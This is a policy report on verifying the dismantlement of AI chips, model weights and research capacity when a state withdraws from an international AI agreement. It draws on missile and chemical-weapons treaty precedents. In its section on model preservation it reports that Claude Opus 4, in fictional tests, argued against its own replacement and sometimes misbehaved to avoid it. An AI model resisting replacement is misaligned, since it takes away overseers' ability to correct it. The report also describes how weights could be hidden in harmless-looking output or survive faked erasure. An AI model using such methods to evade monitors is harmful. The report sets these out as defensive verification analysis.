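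AI chip production depends on very few suppliers. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants support the process used for most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory these chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. A state that gave up its EUV machines could not replace them unless ASML and the Dutch government cooperated.

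Idling a factory is the simplest option. Barnett and colleagues class a verified shutdown as technically ready, since satellite images and electricity use can show that a plant has stopped. But the owner keeps the buildings and machines and could probably resume production within months. Removing the lithography machines would cause a longer delay, because an EUV machine fills several cargo planes and specialists need months to install it. Destroying them gives the greatest assurance but would waste some of the most expensive industrial equipment in the world, much of which also makes chips for phones and ordinary computers.

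The exit clause in the MIRI draft covers too many chip factories. It gives "advanced computer chip manufacturing equipment" as an example of what a state must remove or disable, and the draft defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. That would include factories that make chips for cars and household electronics. But a rule that covered only EUV machines would be too narrow, because China's leading chipmaker already produces AI processors without them. A better clause would cover the production lines that make AI processors and their fast memory, and the plants that join the two together. The state could keep its other production lines but would be banned from converting them to do this work.

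Barnett and colleagues also describe a plan in which every country would stop making new AI chips. Rivals could check this without inspecting data centres. They think the halt could delay dangerous AI by decades even if existing chips remained in use. This assumes that companies have not yet built enough computing power to make dangerous AI possible, which becomes less likely with every year of chip production. Once companies have built enough, existing chips would also have to be taken out of use.

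### The order of work

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave navies six months to make most of their condemned ships unfit for combat and eighteen months to finish disposing of them. A state leaving an AI agreement could similarly power down its clusters early in the notice period and spend the remaining months removing or destroying them.

The work should start with a freeze from the day of notice. No chips should move without approval, and chip factories should stop delivering to customers in the country. The freeze should include unfinished chips, because a wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced factory, so a plant may hold three months' output. The main risk is that the state, which picks the date, moves chips beforehand. The register might not show such moves, because its latest entry could be almost three months old.

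Inspectors would then take an inventory, checking every chip against the register, including spares, unsold stock and chips away for repair. An owner could hide working chips by reporting them as scrap, so the MIRI draft treats a broken chip as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. An inventory cannot find clusters that the state never declared, so inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to look for those separately.

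The state then has to move essential services off the chips before anyone shuts them down. Operators of hospitals, banks and power grids may rely on AI models without knowing which data centre runs them. They would need time to test a replacement, such as rented computing abroad, older software or human staff. Some could keep a set of sixteen chips to run a model themselves. But the state could later gather these exempt chips for a training run, so they should count towards the national total.

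A sudden shutdown could also disturb the electricity grid. In July 2024, about 60 data centres in Virginia switched to backup power at once, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand and forced grid operators to cut generation quickly. Crews should therefore power down large sites in stages agreed with the grid operator. They should also disconnect backup generators and take charge of the storage drives, which may hold copies of model weights.

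The risk of theft is probably highest when crews separate the parts. An H100 is small enough to carry by hand. If one chip in a hundred went missing from a site with 100,000, the thieves would have 1,000 chips worth about $31 million, enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP run in twelve days. Crews could also keep new chips and pack old ones in their place. To reduce both risks, they should record each chip's serial number as they remove it from its server, then immediately seal the chip in a numbered container.

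At the next stage, the chips go to a shredder or a foreign host. A host may withdraw its offer while the chips are in transit, so the plan should name a second destination or provide for destruction if custody fails. Certification comes last, with a record for every chip linking its register entry to its destruction or arrival abroad. The state should not receive a certificate for the whole country while any site is unfinished, because one large data centre would be enough for a banned run.

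### Destruction or storage

Destroying the chips gives the stronger assurance because they no longer need guarding. A new government cannot reverse the destruction, inspectors have to confirm it only once, and no host can change its mind. The departing state could then rebuild only by making or buying chips, which takes time and is hard to hide if its factories are closed.

However, destruction cannot be undone if the state cancels its withdrawal or the danger turns out to be smaller than governments had feared. A government is also more likely to hand over its chips if it expects to get them back.

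A government that leaves the agreement can seize chips stored on its own territory, so storing them at home only pauses their use. Storing them abroad protects almost as well as destroying them if the host is reliable and beyond the owner's military reach. This is probably the better choice for countries that import their chips. The United States and China would have more trouble finding a host that both they and the other parties trusted, and might have to choose between destroying chips and breaking the agreement.

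The choice also depends on the chips' age. AI chips typically have a working life of only a few years, so an owner who recovered them after five years in storage would get back little of their commercial value. But the chips could still perform as many operations per second as when they were new. Crews should therefore destroy old chips first, because their owners would lose little money and the chips would still be useful for a banned training run. The newest chips are best suited to custody abroad, where their owners could continue to use them for permitted services.

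## Deleting models and dealing with know-how

A state that has given up its chips may still have its AI models, the code that trained them and the people who wrote that code. Inspectors can confirm that a particular drive or server no longer holds a model, and they can gather evidence that a company has deleted its copies, but nobody can prove that no copy exists anywhere. The exit clause in the MIRI draft names chips and chip-making equipment but doesn't mention model weights. Sending a model abroad wouldn't remove it, because the original file stays in place.

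### Why models are harder to remove than weapons

Deleting a model, unlike destroying a warhead, may leave a state with everything it had before, because anyone with access can make an identical copy without altering the original. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 700 gigabytes, so it fits on a pocket-sized drive. A data-centre link running at 400 gigabits per second could transfer it in 14 seconds.

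Ordinary use creates many copies of a model, because each group of chips that runs it needs its own copy in memory. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could hold more than 6,000 copies of V3 if it ran the model on groups of sixteen. Developers also keep backups and test versions, often on rented servers in several countries. Autonomous AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may leave more copies on machines the developer does not control.

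One surviving copy could save a state years of work. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need eight years to repeat that training, but they could run a saved copy immediately. They could also train the copy for another 10^23 FLOP, the most the MIRI draft allows for an existing model, in about ten weeks. Larger improvements would take many more chips, so an agreement has to rely mainly on controlling hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also describes hardware as easier to restrict than data and algorithms.

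Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using openly released weights. An exit clause should therefore cover only unreleased models, since ordering a state to delete a file that anyone can download would be pointless.

### What inspectors can establish

"The model has been deleted" can mean three things, and the evidence for each is very different:

| Claim | Best available evidence | Can inspectors establish it? |
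|---|---|---|
| This device holds no copy | Destroyed storage or a proof of erasure | Yes, if they control the device |
| This organisation holds no copy | Storage inventories, access logs, interviews and sworn statements | Only with some degree of confidence |
| No copy exists anywhere | None | No |

Finding a copy of a model on one hidden drive would disprove the claim that an organisation no longer has it, but no number of clean drives would prove that claim. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the fact that negative claims are easier to disprove than to prove among the basic challenges of checking AI agreements.

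Monitoring a data centre's output would help only a little. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a developer could encode forbidden weights in output that looks harmless. Inspectors who arrive after a state gives notice would face a worse problem, because anyone who wanted to keep a copy could have made one months earlier.

### Wiping and destroying drives

The usual American reference for erasing a device is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced one from 2014. It defines sanitisation as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort", so the right method depends on who might try to recover the data.

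The guidelines distinguish three levels. Clearing overwrites data through a drive's ordinary commands, so that simple recovery software cannot retrieve it. Purging is meant to prevent recovery even by a well-equipped laboratory, for example by using an erase command built into the drive. Destroying is meant to do the same and also makes the drive unusable. For most technical details, the new edition refers readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883 or to National Security Agency specifications.

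Clearing is a poor choice for model weights because flash drives keep spare storage that ordinary commands cannot reach. Purging depends on the manufacturer having built the erase command properly, and the new edition gives advice on how far to trust it. That advice is written for an owner who wants the erasure to work, but a departing state might want it to fail and could have altered the drive's internal software to report success falsely.

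Cryptographic erasure has a similar weakness. If a drive has always encrypted its contents, the owner can make them unreadable in seconds by destroying the key. But this only works if the drive never held an unencrypted copy and nobody kept a copy of the key. Foreign inspectors can't be sure of either, although a company using the method to protect customer records usually can.

The method would work much better if developers had kept the weights encrypted from the start. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), which proposes secure processors for AI chips, suggests that such hardware could require any weights that leave it to be encrypted. Destroying the keys would then disable every exported copy at once. The report acknowledges that engineers would first have to solve several technical problems. The system would also not cover models trained on today's chips.

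Shredding is the best option for the drives in a data centre. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server comes with ten drives and about 30 terabytes of main storage, enough for more than forty copies of V3. A site with 100,000 H100s in such servers would have about 125,000 drives. The pieces must be very small, because an intact memory chip could still be readable. American rules for classified flash drives require particles no larger than two millimetres. The work is tedious, but drives cost far less than AI chips and are easy to replace. Shredding would also let inspectors certify the destruction of each listed drive without having to trust its software.

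### Proofs of secure erasure

A state that leaves the agreement may keep some machines, such as sets of up to sixteen H100-equivalents, and a foreign host may keep others running. Inspectors cannot shred these machines, so they need evidence that no forbidden model remains on them.

Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a method in 2010 for small devices such as sensors. They wanted to remove any malicious software before installing an update. The protocol has five steps:

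1. The inspector establishes how much memory the device has and isolates it from other machines.
2. The inspector sends enough random numbers to fill all the memory except a small fixed program.
3. The device writes the numbers over everything it holds.
4. The inspector supplies a key at the end, and the device uses it to calculate a short code from the entire contents of its memory.
5. The inspector makes the same calculation and compares the results.

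Nobody can compress random numbers, so a device that gives the right answer had no room for anything else. *ASSURED* (2018) describes a simpler version in which the device sends all the numbers back. Either way, the proof fails if the device has memory that the inspector doesn't know about, or if another machine can store the numbers and answer for the device.

Later work tries to relax the need for isolation. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc et al., 2024) presents a protocol that a team has since tried on Nvidia's H200 chips, and samdorey's blog post *Memory Wipes* reports the results. In this protocol, the inspector sends a short starting number, and the machine uses it to calculate values that fill its memory. Each value comes from a hash function, which turns earlier values into a new number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation.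 The inspector then asks for values from random locations and allows very little time for each answer.

A machine that had kept a model instead of the values would have to recalculate the missing ones. The number of hashes it could complete before the deadline is:

**q = hashes per second × time allowed for an answer**

The proof is secure if recalculating any value the inspector might request takes more than q hashes. The main processor in the tests could compute 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed for each answer. The team arranged the values so that recalculating a missing one would take at least 65,536 hashes.

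At first this was far too slow. The team calculated that filling 130 gibibytes of memory in one piece would take 61 hours, because the machine has to produce about 2,000 temporary values for every one it keeps. Dividing the memory into sections made the process much faster. From its measurements, the team estimates that wiping the memory of one server tray with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. Drives are still slow to fill. One terabyte took about an hour and a half, and the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than a day.

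These results are promising, but the method is not ready for a treaty. The team had to correct its first published timings because they left out part of the security requirement. It also expects to leave up to one gibibyte unwiped on each machine for the operating system and drivers. That matters little on one machine, but a thousand machines could together hide a model the size of V3 in pieces. Inspectors would also have to wipe every connected machine at the same time, or the owner could move the model from one to another. Network switches have memory too, and the team has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

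Physical guards would still be necessary. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring data centres, treats memory wiping as one supporting measure and assumes that guards or sensors watch who enters and what equipment they touch. A proof of erasure adds little for machines that will be shredded, because their working memory loses its contents when the power goes off and crews can destroy the drives.

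### Orders to delete models

Regulators have already forced companies to delete AI models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement order required Everalbum to delete those photos and any face-recognition models it had developed with improperly obtained images.

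A year later, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case over a weight-loss app for children. The government alleged that they had collected children's data without proper parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any models or algorithms they built with the data. In 2023 the FTC went further and required Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, to delete the images from its face-recognition system and the algorithms developed with them, and to tell other companies that held the images or algorithms to do the same.

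Everalbum and WW had to confirm the deletion in writing, under penalty of perjury. FTC orders normally also let officials demand records and interview staff. But officials did not have to search every drive or prove that no copy survived. The arrangement works because lying is risky for a company and its managers, who are subject to the laws of the government they would be deceiving.

A departing state could require the same sworn statements from its AI companies, and an agreement should include this requirement. The statements would help a government that wanted to comply but worried that a company was cheating. If the government had ordered the company to keep a copy, it would have no reason to prosecute anyone for lying. Other states could improve the evidence by interviewing system administrators separately and comparing their accounts with backup logs.

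The Everalbum case also shows that a deletion order can leave a company able to build new models. The company, by then renamed Paravision, lost the right to use some data and models, but said that it had already released a new face-recognition model built without its users' photos.

Most recent research on verified deletion deals with the narrower problem of machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of particular training data from a model that stays in use. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) surveys ways to check whether this has worked, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes proofs that a developer could give without revealing the weights. But a developer who proves that one version of a model no longer depends on certain data may still have the old version.

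Other surveys describe this limit explicitly. *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites research in which a dishonest provider secretly keeps the data and still passes the check. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) notes that a cryptographic proof can show that a developer ran the deletion procedure correctly, but not that every copy was erased. There appears to be no published method that can prove every copy is gone.

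### Keeping models in sealed custody

At least one leading developer has promised not to delete its models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

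Anthropic gives several reasons for preserving the weights of old models. Researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones, and some users value a particular model. More speculatively, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 also argued against its own replacement and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to avoid being replaced. Anthropic thinks preserving weights may reduce the risk of such behavior.

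A law on dismantlement could override such a promise, but an AI agreement should take the research argument seriously. If the agreement is meant to last until scientists can make advanced AI safe, they will need models to study, and permanent deletion would destroy them. It would also destroy the reference copy that inspectors might need to recognise a forbidden model they found later.

Sealed custody would preserve the weights while keeping them from the departing state. The developer would encrypt one copy, and several governments would each hold part of the key, so that none could open the file alone. The copy would be stored abroad in a vault with no AI chips, and crews would destroy the drives that had held the other copies. The parties could return the model if the state rejoined or the agreement ended safely.

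The custodian would need to know that it had received the real model. *A system overview* suggests that developers register a cryptographic fingerprint of each version with an independent body. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the whole file. It reveals nothing useful about the weights, but any change to the file would produce a different fingerprint. If developers registered their models early in the agreement, the custodian could check the file against the register before sealing it. Fingerprints are less useful for finding hidden copies, since a cheat could alter one weight and the fingerprint would no longer match.

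*Proof of retention*, a proposal for making preservation credible to future AI models, estimates that storing a large model for thirty years would cost about $10,000, including spare copies. Guarding the vault would cost more, because its files would be among the most valuable in the world and would attract thieves and intelligence agencies. The shared key would limit the damage from a theft.

Custody gives the other parties no more proof than deletion does, because a custodian can show that it has a copy but not that it has the only one. But a company would lose less by handing over a model than by deleting it, so it might have less reason to hide a copy. Custody is therefore the better default for unreleased models, with deletion for any that the parties consider too dangerous to keep.

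### Training code, data and skill

Deleting the weights would not stop a state from training new ones once it had chips. Training code takes up much less space than a model, and the text used to train a large one, much of it from the public internet, would fit on a handful of hard drives. Handing over companies' private code and specially prepared data would delay a successor project somewhat, but the companies' engineers would still know how to do the work.

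Skill may fade if nobody uses it. The United States found in the 2000s that it could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, because it had kept poor records and most of the experts had left. Engineers took years to recover the process. People who have run very large training projects probably also have practical knowledge that never appears in papers. After a decade without such projects, a departing state might have to relearn it.

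Forgetting would probably be slower in AI because much more of the knowledge is public and members could keep practising on smaller training runs. Existing models can also write code and explain machine-learning methods, so a saved model would preserve some of the know-how.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading developers have around 5,000 technical staff, and think that a few hundred of these are critical. They base the estimate on six companies' announcements and technical papers, which list 2,708 contributors in total, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and they allow for companies that publish less. More widely, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

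### Restricting research and employing former researchers

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. The restrictions cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. A division of the technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled, and so monitored, or banned. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research, or help others do it.

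These restrictions would bind a departing state only until its withdrawal took effect, but the remaining members would still have to stop their own companies and citizens from helping it. American export law offers one way to do this, because it treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Losing outside help could leave a country with few experts badly short of expertise, but it would probably matter less to the United States or China, which already have thousands of experts.

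To check compliance, Article IX provides for American and Chinese officials to interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones. The researcher's own government could supervise the interviews. The technical body could also track where these people work and place auditors in organisations that might be doing banned research. Each country would need a domestic agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. The earlier version on the website If Anyone Builds It also provided for monitoring researchers' whereabouts.

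When a state leaves the agreement, these records could show which teams have the skills to restart a banned project. The state could agree to disband those teams during its notice period, but they could reassemble soon afterwards. Offering the researchers other work would be a better use of that time.

The precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It grew out of an American programme to secure Soviet weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many weapons scientists had lost their pay, so the United States, the European Union and Japan funded civilian research projects for them, partly to keep them from selling their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea.

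There is some evidence that the grants worked. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that roughly a fifth would consider working in such a country. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to consider it, though the survey measured intentions rather than later behaviour.

AI researchers would cost far more. Paying 5,000 of them $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, more than the $3.1 billion price of 100,000 H100s. Paying only the few hundred whom Scher and colleagues consider critical would make the scheme affordable. Members could also offer visas. In 1992 the US Congress authorised up to 750 for scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other advanced technology.

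The host government is the larger difficulty. Russia accepted the centre when it was short of money, but announced in 2010 that it would leave, and the headquarters later moved to Kazakhstan. A state that quit an AI agreement in order to build superintelligence would want its best researchers on the project. It could outbid foreign employers or forbid the researchers to leave the country.

### The civil-liberties objection

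Restrictions on research would affect many people who had done nothing wrong. A mathematician might be unable to publish a more efficient algorithm, and someone who had left an AI company years ago could still have to answer questions from foreign officials. A repressive government could use the same powers to watch scientists it distrusted for other reasons.

Scher and colleagues point out that democracies already restrict some dangerous knowledge. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. A 1951 law lets the American government keep patent applications secret. But courts have never settled whether the nuclear rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the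 case after similar information appeared elsewhere. An AI ban could fail in the same way, because one publication abroad would defeat it.

They also answer that the alternative would be worse for freedom. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. An agreement would give societies time to prepare for this. Narrow legal powers, international control and transparency could reduce abuse. The argument is strongest for readers who expect superintelligence soon, because those who think it distant or unlikely would be accepting surveillance now to prevent something that might never happen.

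The risk that a government will leave the agreement adds little to the case for monitoring thousands of researchers, because that government could end the interviews as soon as it left. A narrower system would monitor only people who had led large training projects, let them appeal to a court, and expire after a set number of years. It would exempt most of those 70,000 conference attendees, but could miss a small group with a new method that needed few chips.

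## Checking that declared hardware has been destroyed or disabled

Inspectors could check the destruction of declared AI chips today, using methods that have already worked for missiles and chemical weapons. This is easier than checking that a company has deleted a model, because nobody can copy a chip and an inspector can watch it go into a shredder. Chips that a state has only switched off or stored could run again, so inspectors have to keep checking them for as long as they exist.

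Verification specialists distinguish correctness, which is whether a state's declaration is true, from completeness, which is whether it covers everything the state has. Watching chips being shredded tests only correctness, because a state could destroy every chip on its register and still have a data centre that it never declared.

### One chip from register to certificate

Suppose a government gives notice of withdrawal, and one of its companies has a hall of 100,000 H100s. The chips should already be in the register that Article V of the MIRI draft requires, but the register has to include serial numbers only "where available". That is too weak for dismantlement, because inspectors who know only that the hall contains 100,000 chips cannot tell whether someone has replaced a working chip with a dead one.

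An H100 has its serial number on a label, and operators can also read it through software. A cheater could move the label to a dead chip or alter what the software reports. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that some US–Russian treaties relied on serial numbers to track missiles, while IAEA seals contain identifiers that are harder to copy. American laboratories developed a missile tag made of reflective particles in clear resin, whose random pattern is very hard to reproduce. Inspectors could put a similar tag on each chip and photograph it when they first check the register.

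Before the crew removes the chip, an inspector checks the label, the software and the tag against the register. The crew then takes the chip out of its server and packs it in a numbered container, which the inspector seals. The seal shows whether anyone has opened the container, though it cannot prevent them from doing so. The IAEA's traditional metal seal has a unique pattern of scratches inside its cap, which staff record before use and check afterwards. The agency has more than 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities and over 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

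During transport, everyone who hands over or receives the container signs a custody record and checks the seal. The MIRI draft lets the Coalition Technical Body demand such records. If the chips are going abroad, the sending and receiving countries must also agree the route and handover with that body. Baker suggests cameras and GPS trackers in the vehicles. If the container arrives with a broken seal, inspectors should check every chip again, and any missing chip should still count as the sending state's.

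At the shredder, an inspector opens the container, reads the serial number again and watches until the chip is shredded. The state then submits a destruction certificate to the technical body, and the chip should come off the register only after that. The same applies to broken chips, which the draft counts as working until then. Article V also forbids parties to destroy chips without oversight, even if they intend to comply.

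Iraq's experience shows why inspectors should be present when hardware is destroyed. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned missiles and chemical weapons. It could not prove afterwards what it had destroyed, and the United States and Britain cited the missing weapons as a reason for invading in 2003. A departing state that shredded its own chips in private could face similar suspicion.

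The number of inspectors should be manageable. On the rough estimate used earlier, fifty crews could empty a site of 100,000 H100s in about sixteen days, or fifteen such sites in eight months. A country with five million H100s would need four groups of fifty crews to finish in that time. With one inspector for each crew, that makes 200 inspectors, plus relief staff and people to watch the shredders.

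### Destruction rules in the missile treaties

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy, within three years, all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States eliminated 846 and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to the Atomic Archive's summary, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987), which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) publishes online, left crews little discretion. Immediately before the work began, an inspector from the other side recorded the type and number of items and could ask to look inside the missile canisters. Crews then burned, crushed, cut or blew up each item in the specified way. When they cut up a launcher, they had to avoid its assembly joints so that nobody could bolt it back together.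 Inspectors watched burning missile stages without a break, and both sides confirmed the result in writing.

START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, used similar rules and added some that would suit AI chips. Under its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*, inspectors and their hosts read a mobile missile's unique identifier before crews destroyed the missile. An empty silo still counted as holding a missile until crews had excavated it to a depth of eight metres or blasted it to six. The owner then had to leave the hole open for 90 days so that satellites could see it.

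| Treaty rule | Purpose | Equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| INF: record each item just before destroying it | Prevent a last-minute swap | Read the serial number at the shredder |
| INF: cut away from assembly joints | Prevent reassembly | Break the processor and its memory, as well as the circuit board |
| START I: count a silo as loaded until it is unusable | Give no credit for unfinished work | Keep the chip on the register until its certificate arrives |
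| START I: leave the destroyed silo open for 90 days | Let satellites confirm the work | Leave the site's dismantled cooling units outdoors |

The satellite rule would help least, because removing the cooling units would not show where the chips went. Chips are also much easier to smuggle than missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union stationed teams of 30 at the gates of former missile assembly plants, who had to check only objects large enough to hold a banned missile. Guards at a chip-shredding site would have to search people, bags and rubbish.

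START I also shows the risk of leaving destruction methods to be agreed later. According to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the treaty had no procedure for destroying heavy bombers without tail sections, so their destruction had to wait until a joint commission agreed on one. If the MIRI draft's annex on destroying chips were still unwritten when a state gave notice, the state could correctly say that it had no approved way to destroy its chips.

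### Destruction of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the longest record of supervised destruction. In July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) announced that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents from eight countries. OPCW inspectors were present while the destruction plants operated, so they did not have to infer from records what had happened.

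The convention lets each state choose how to destroy its weapons, provided the result is essentially irreversible, but forbids dumping them at sea, burying them or burning them in open pits. An AI agreement could similarly limit the size of the processor and memory chip fragments that remain, ban methods that break only the circuit board, and let the state choose its machinery. The parties would then not need to negotiate again for every new chip design.

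States also declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities. They destroyed most of them and, with the OPCW's approval, converted the others to peaceful uses. Inspectors had a right of access to each converted plant for ten years afterward. Chip factories that switch from AI processors to car chips would need a similar rule, because their owners could switch them back. Almost all of the ten years would fall after a departing state's withdrawal, so the right of access would have to outlast the treaty.

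The OPCW's 2023 announcement covered only declared stockpiles. Inspectors confirmed in 2017 that Russia's declared stockpile had been destroyed. A year later, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent of a type the Soviet Union had developed.

### What a random sample can establish

Inspectors should check every chip's serial number, since this is quick and crews have to handle every chip anyway. But a state could put real labels on dead or cheaper chips and keep the good ones. To detect this, inspectors can test whether chips are genuine and work. Testing every chip would take much longer than reading serial numbers, so they can test a random sample before the crew dismantles the servers.

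The chance of finding at least one false chip is:

**probability = 1 − (1 − share of false chips)^(number tested)**

If 1 per cent of a large batch is false, a chip picked at random has a 99 per cent chance of being genuine. The chance that 300 chips picked this way are all genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so testing 300 chips gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false chip. Baker gives the IAEA's standard for the most sensitive nuclear materials as a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion from a declared site. Testing 230 chips would meet that standard.

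A clean sample shows that a batch with 1 per cent of false chips would probably have failed the test, but not that there is a 95 per cent chance that every chip in the batch is genuine. A smaller fraud could easily pass, and even 1 per cent of a large site is a lot of computing power. The next table shows how many chips inspectors would have to test at a site of 100,000 H100s for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false chip. The last column shows how long the diverted chips would take to complete a training run at the MIRI limit.

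| False chips in the batch | Chips to test | Time for the diverted chips to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 300 | 12 days |
| 100 | About 2,950 | 4 months |
| 16 | About 17,000 | 2 years |

The familiar sample of 300 chips would therefore be too small for an agreement that treats 10^24 FLOP as dangerous. Testing 3,000 is a more sensible minimum for a site of this size. Inspectors would have to test nearly a fifth of the chips to detect the loss of just sixteen, which would probably not be worth it.

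Inspectors also have to choose the chips one by one, not by server. H100s usually sit in servers of eight. If inspectors picked 38 servers and tested all 304 chips in them, a state that had grouped its false chips in the same servers would reduce the chance of finding any from 95 to 32 per cent. The test may also miss some false chips. If it recognised only half of them, inspectors testing a random sample of 300 chips would detect the fraud 78 per cent of the time.

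Honest mistakes can look like cheating. If clerks had mistyped one serial number in a thousand, a sample of 300 would contain at least one mismatch about a quarter of the time, even if nobody had cheated. The agreement should specify in advance what happens after a mismatch. A larger sample from the same site would be a reasonable first step, because a typing error, unlike a swap, would usually leave a working chip in place.

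### Protecting secrets during inspections

Nuclear weapons inspectors have to confirm what an object is without learning how it works. Under the INF Treaty, the owner could avoid part of this problem by removing the warhead's nuclear device and the missile's guidance equipment before the missile reached the destruction site. Inspectors therefore did not verify that the nuclear devices were destroyed.

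In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began developing a way to examine warhead material inside a closed container. Detectors measure the material's radiation, and a computer checks whether, for example, the material contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium. Equipment called an information barrier hides the detailed measurements, so inspectors see only a green or red light. The owner has to trust that the barrier leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to trust that the light is correct. To check both, the two sides can build several identical devices and choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

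Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all in 2014. Their method borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a branch of cryptography in which someone proves a claim without revealing anything else. It compares a warhead with a reference that both sides accept as genuine:

1. The owner secretly loads sets of detectors with counts that are the reverse of the pattern a genuine warhead would produce.
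2. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference and which goes behind the warhead under test.
3. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and adds its own pattern to the counts.
4. If the objects match, both sets show the same even total, which reveals nothing about the design.

If the owner loaded one set of detectors to match a fake, the inspector might place that set behind the genuine warhead, and the total would be uneven. A team including Glaser and Goldston tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes.

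Dismantling a data centre should rarely need anything so elaborate. The main secrets are model weights, training code and customers' data, and crews can shred the drives that hold them without letting inspectors read anything. H100s are commercial products that inspectors could examine elsewhere, but some companies design AI chips for their own use and would not want a rival government to study them. Inspectors should therefore not X-ray these custom chips or take fragments away.

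Inspectors could test a chip before its removal by giving it random calculations and measuring how quickly it returned the right answers. This would show that the hardware worked, without revealing anything about a company's models. Each side should also be able to examine the test equipment. Baker describes a typical arrangement under START I, in which the hosts escorted the inspectors and checked their instruments, and the inspectors could use calibration standards to check the instruments for sabotage.

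The secrecy problem is much harder if the chips keep working, for instance because a foreign host runs them for permitted services. Inspectors then need to know what the chips are calculating, which may involve a company's most valuable model or a military secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for checking calculations privately. Inspectors don't need such a facility to confirm that a chip has been destroyed.

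### Chips that are switched off or stored

The time between inspections of stored chips has to be shorter than the time the owner would need to put them to use. The IAEA applies this principle to nuclear material, which it inspects every one, three or twelve months depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. Chips stored outside their servers would take a few weeks to reinstall, so weekly visits, with seals and cameras in between, might be enough.

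A data centre that is merely switched off needs continuous monitoring, because its owner could restart it within hours. 100,000 H100s could then complete a 10^24 FLOP run in less than three more hours. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within twelve hours of arriving at an international airport. Twelve hours is fast by the standards of arms control, but inspectors could still arrive after the run had finished.

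Electricity meters could give an earlier warning. If 100,000 H100s and their cooling need about 140 megawatts, 1,000 need about 1.4 megawatts. That would stand out in a building that should be using power only for lights and security, but it could go unnoticed within the normal variation of a site that also runs ordinary computing. Inspectors would have to meter every supply, including the backup generators.

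Researchers have proposed several other ways to monitor chips, mostly to find out what working chips are doing. Their usefulness for dismantlement varies:

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | Registered chips are present, unplugged or destroyed | Usable almost at once | The state has to grant access |
| Power and heat readings | Many chips are running | Simple meters exist; identifying the type of work needs research | Ordinary computing can hide a small group |
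| Network monitoring | Chips are exchanging data as they would in training | Needs development | The equipment must be secure against both sides |
| On-chip identity and location | A particular chip is working in roughly the right place | Needs stronger security | A thief could copy the chip's secret key |
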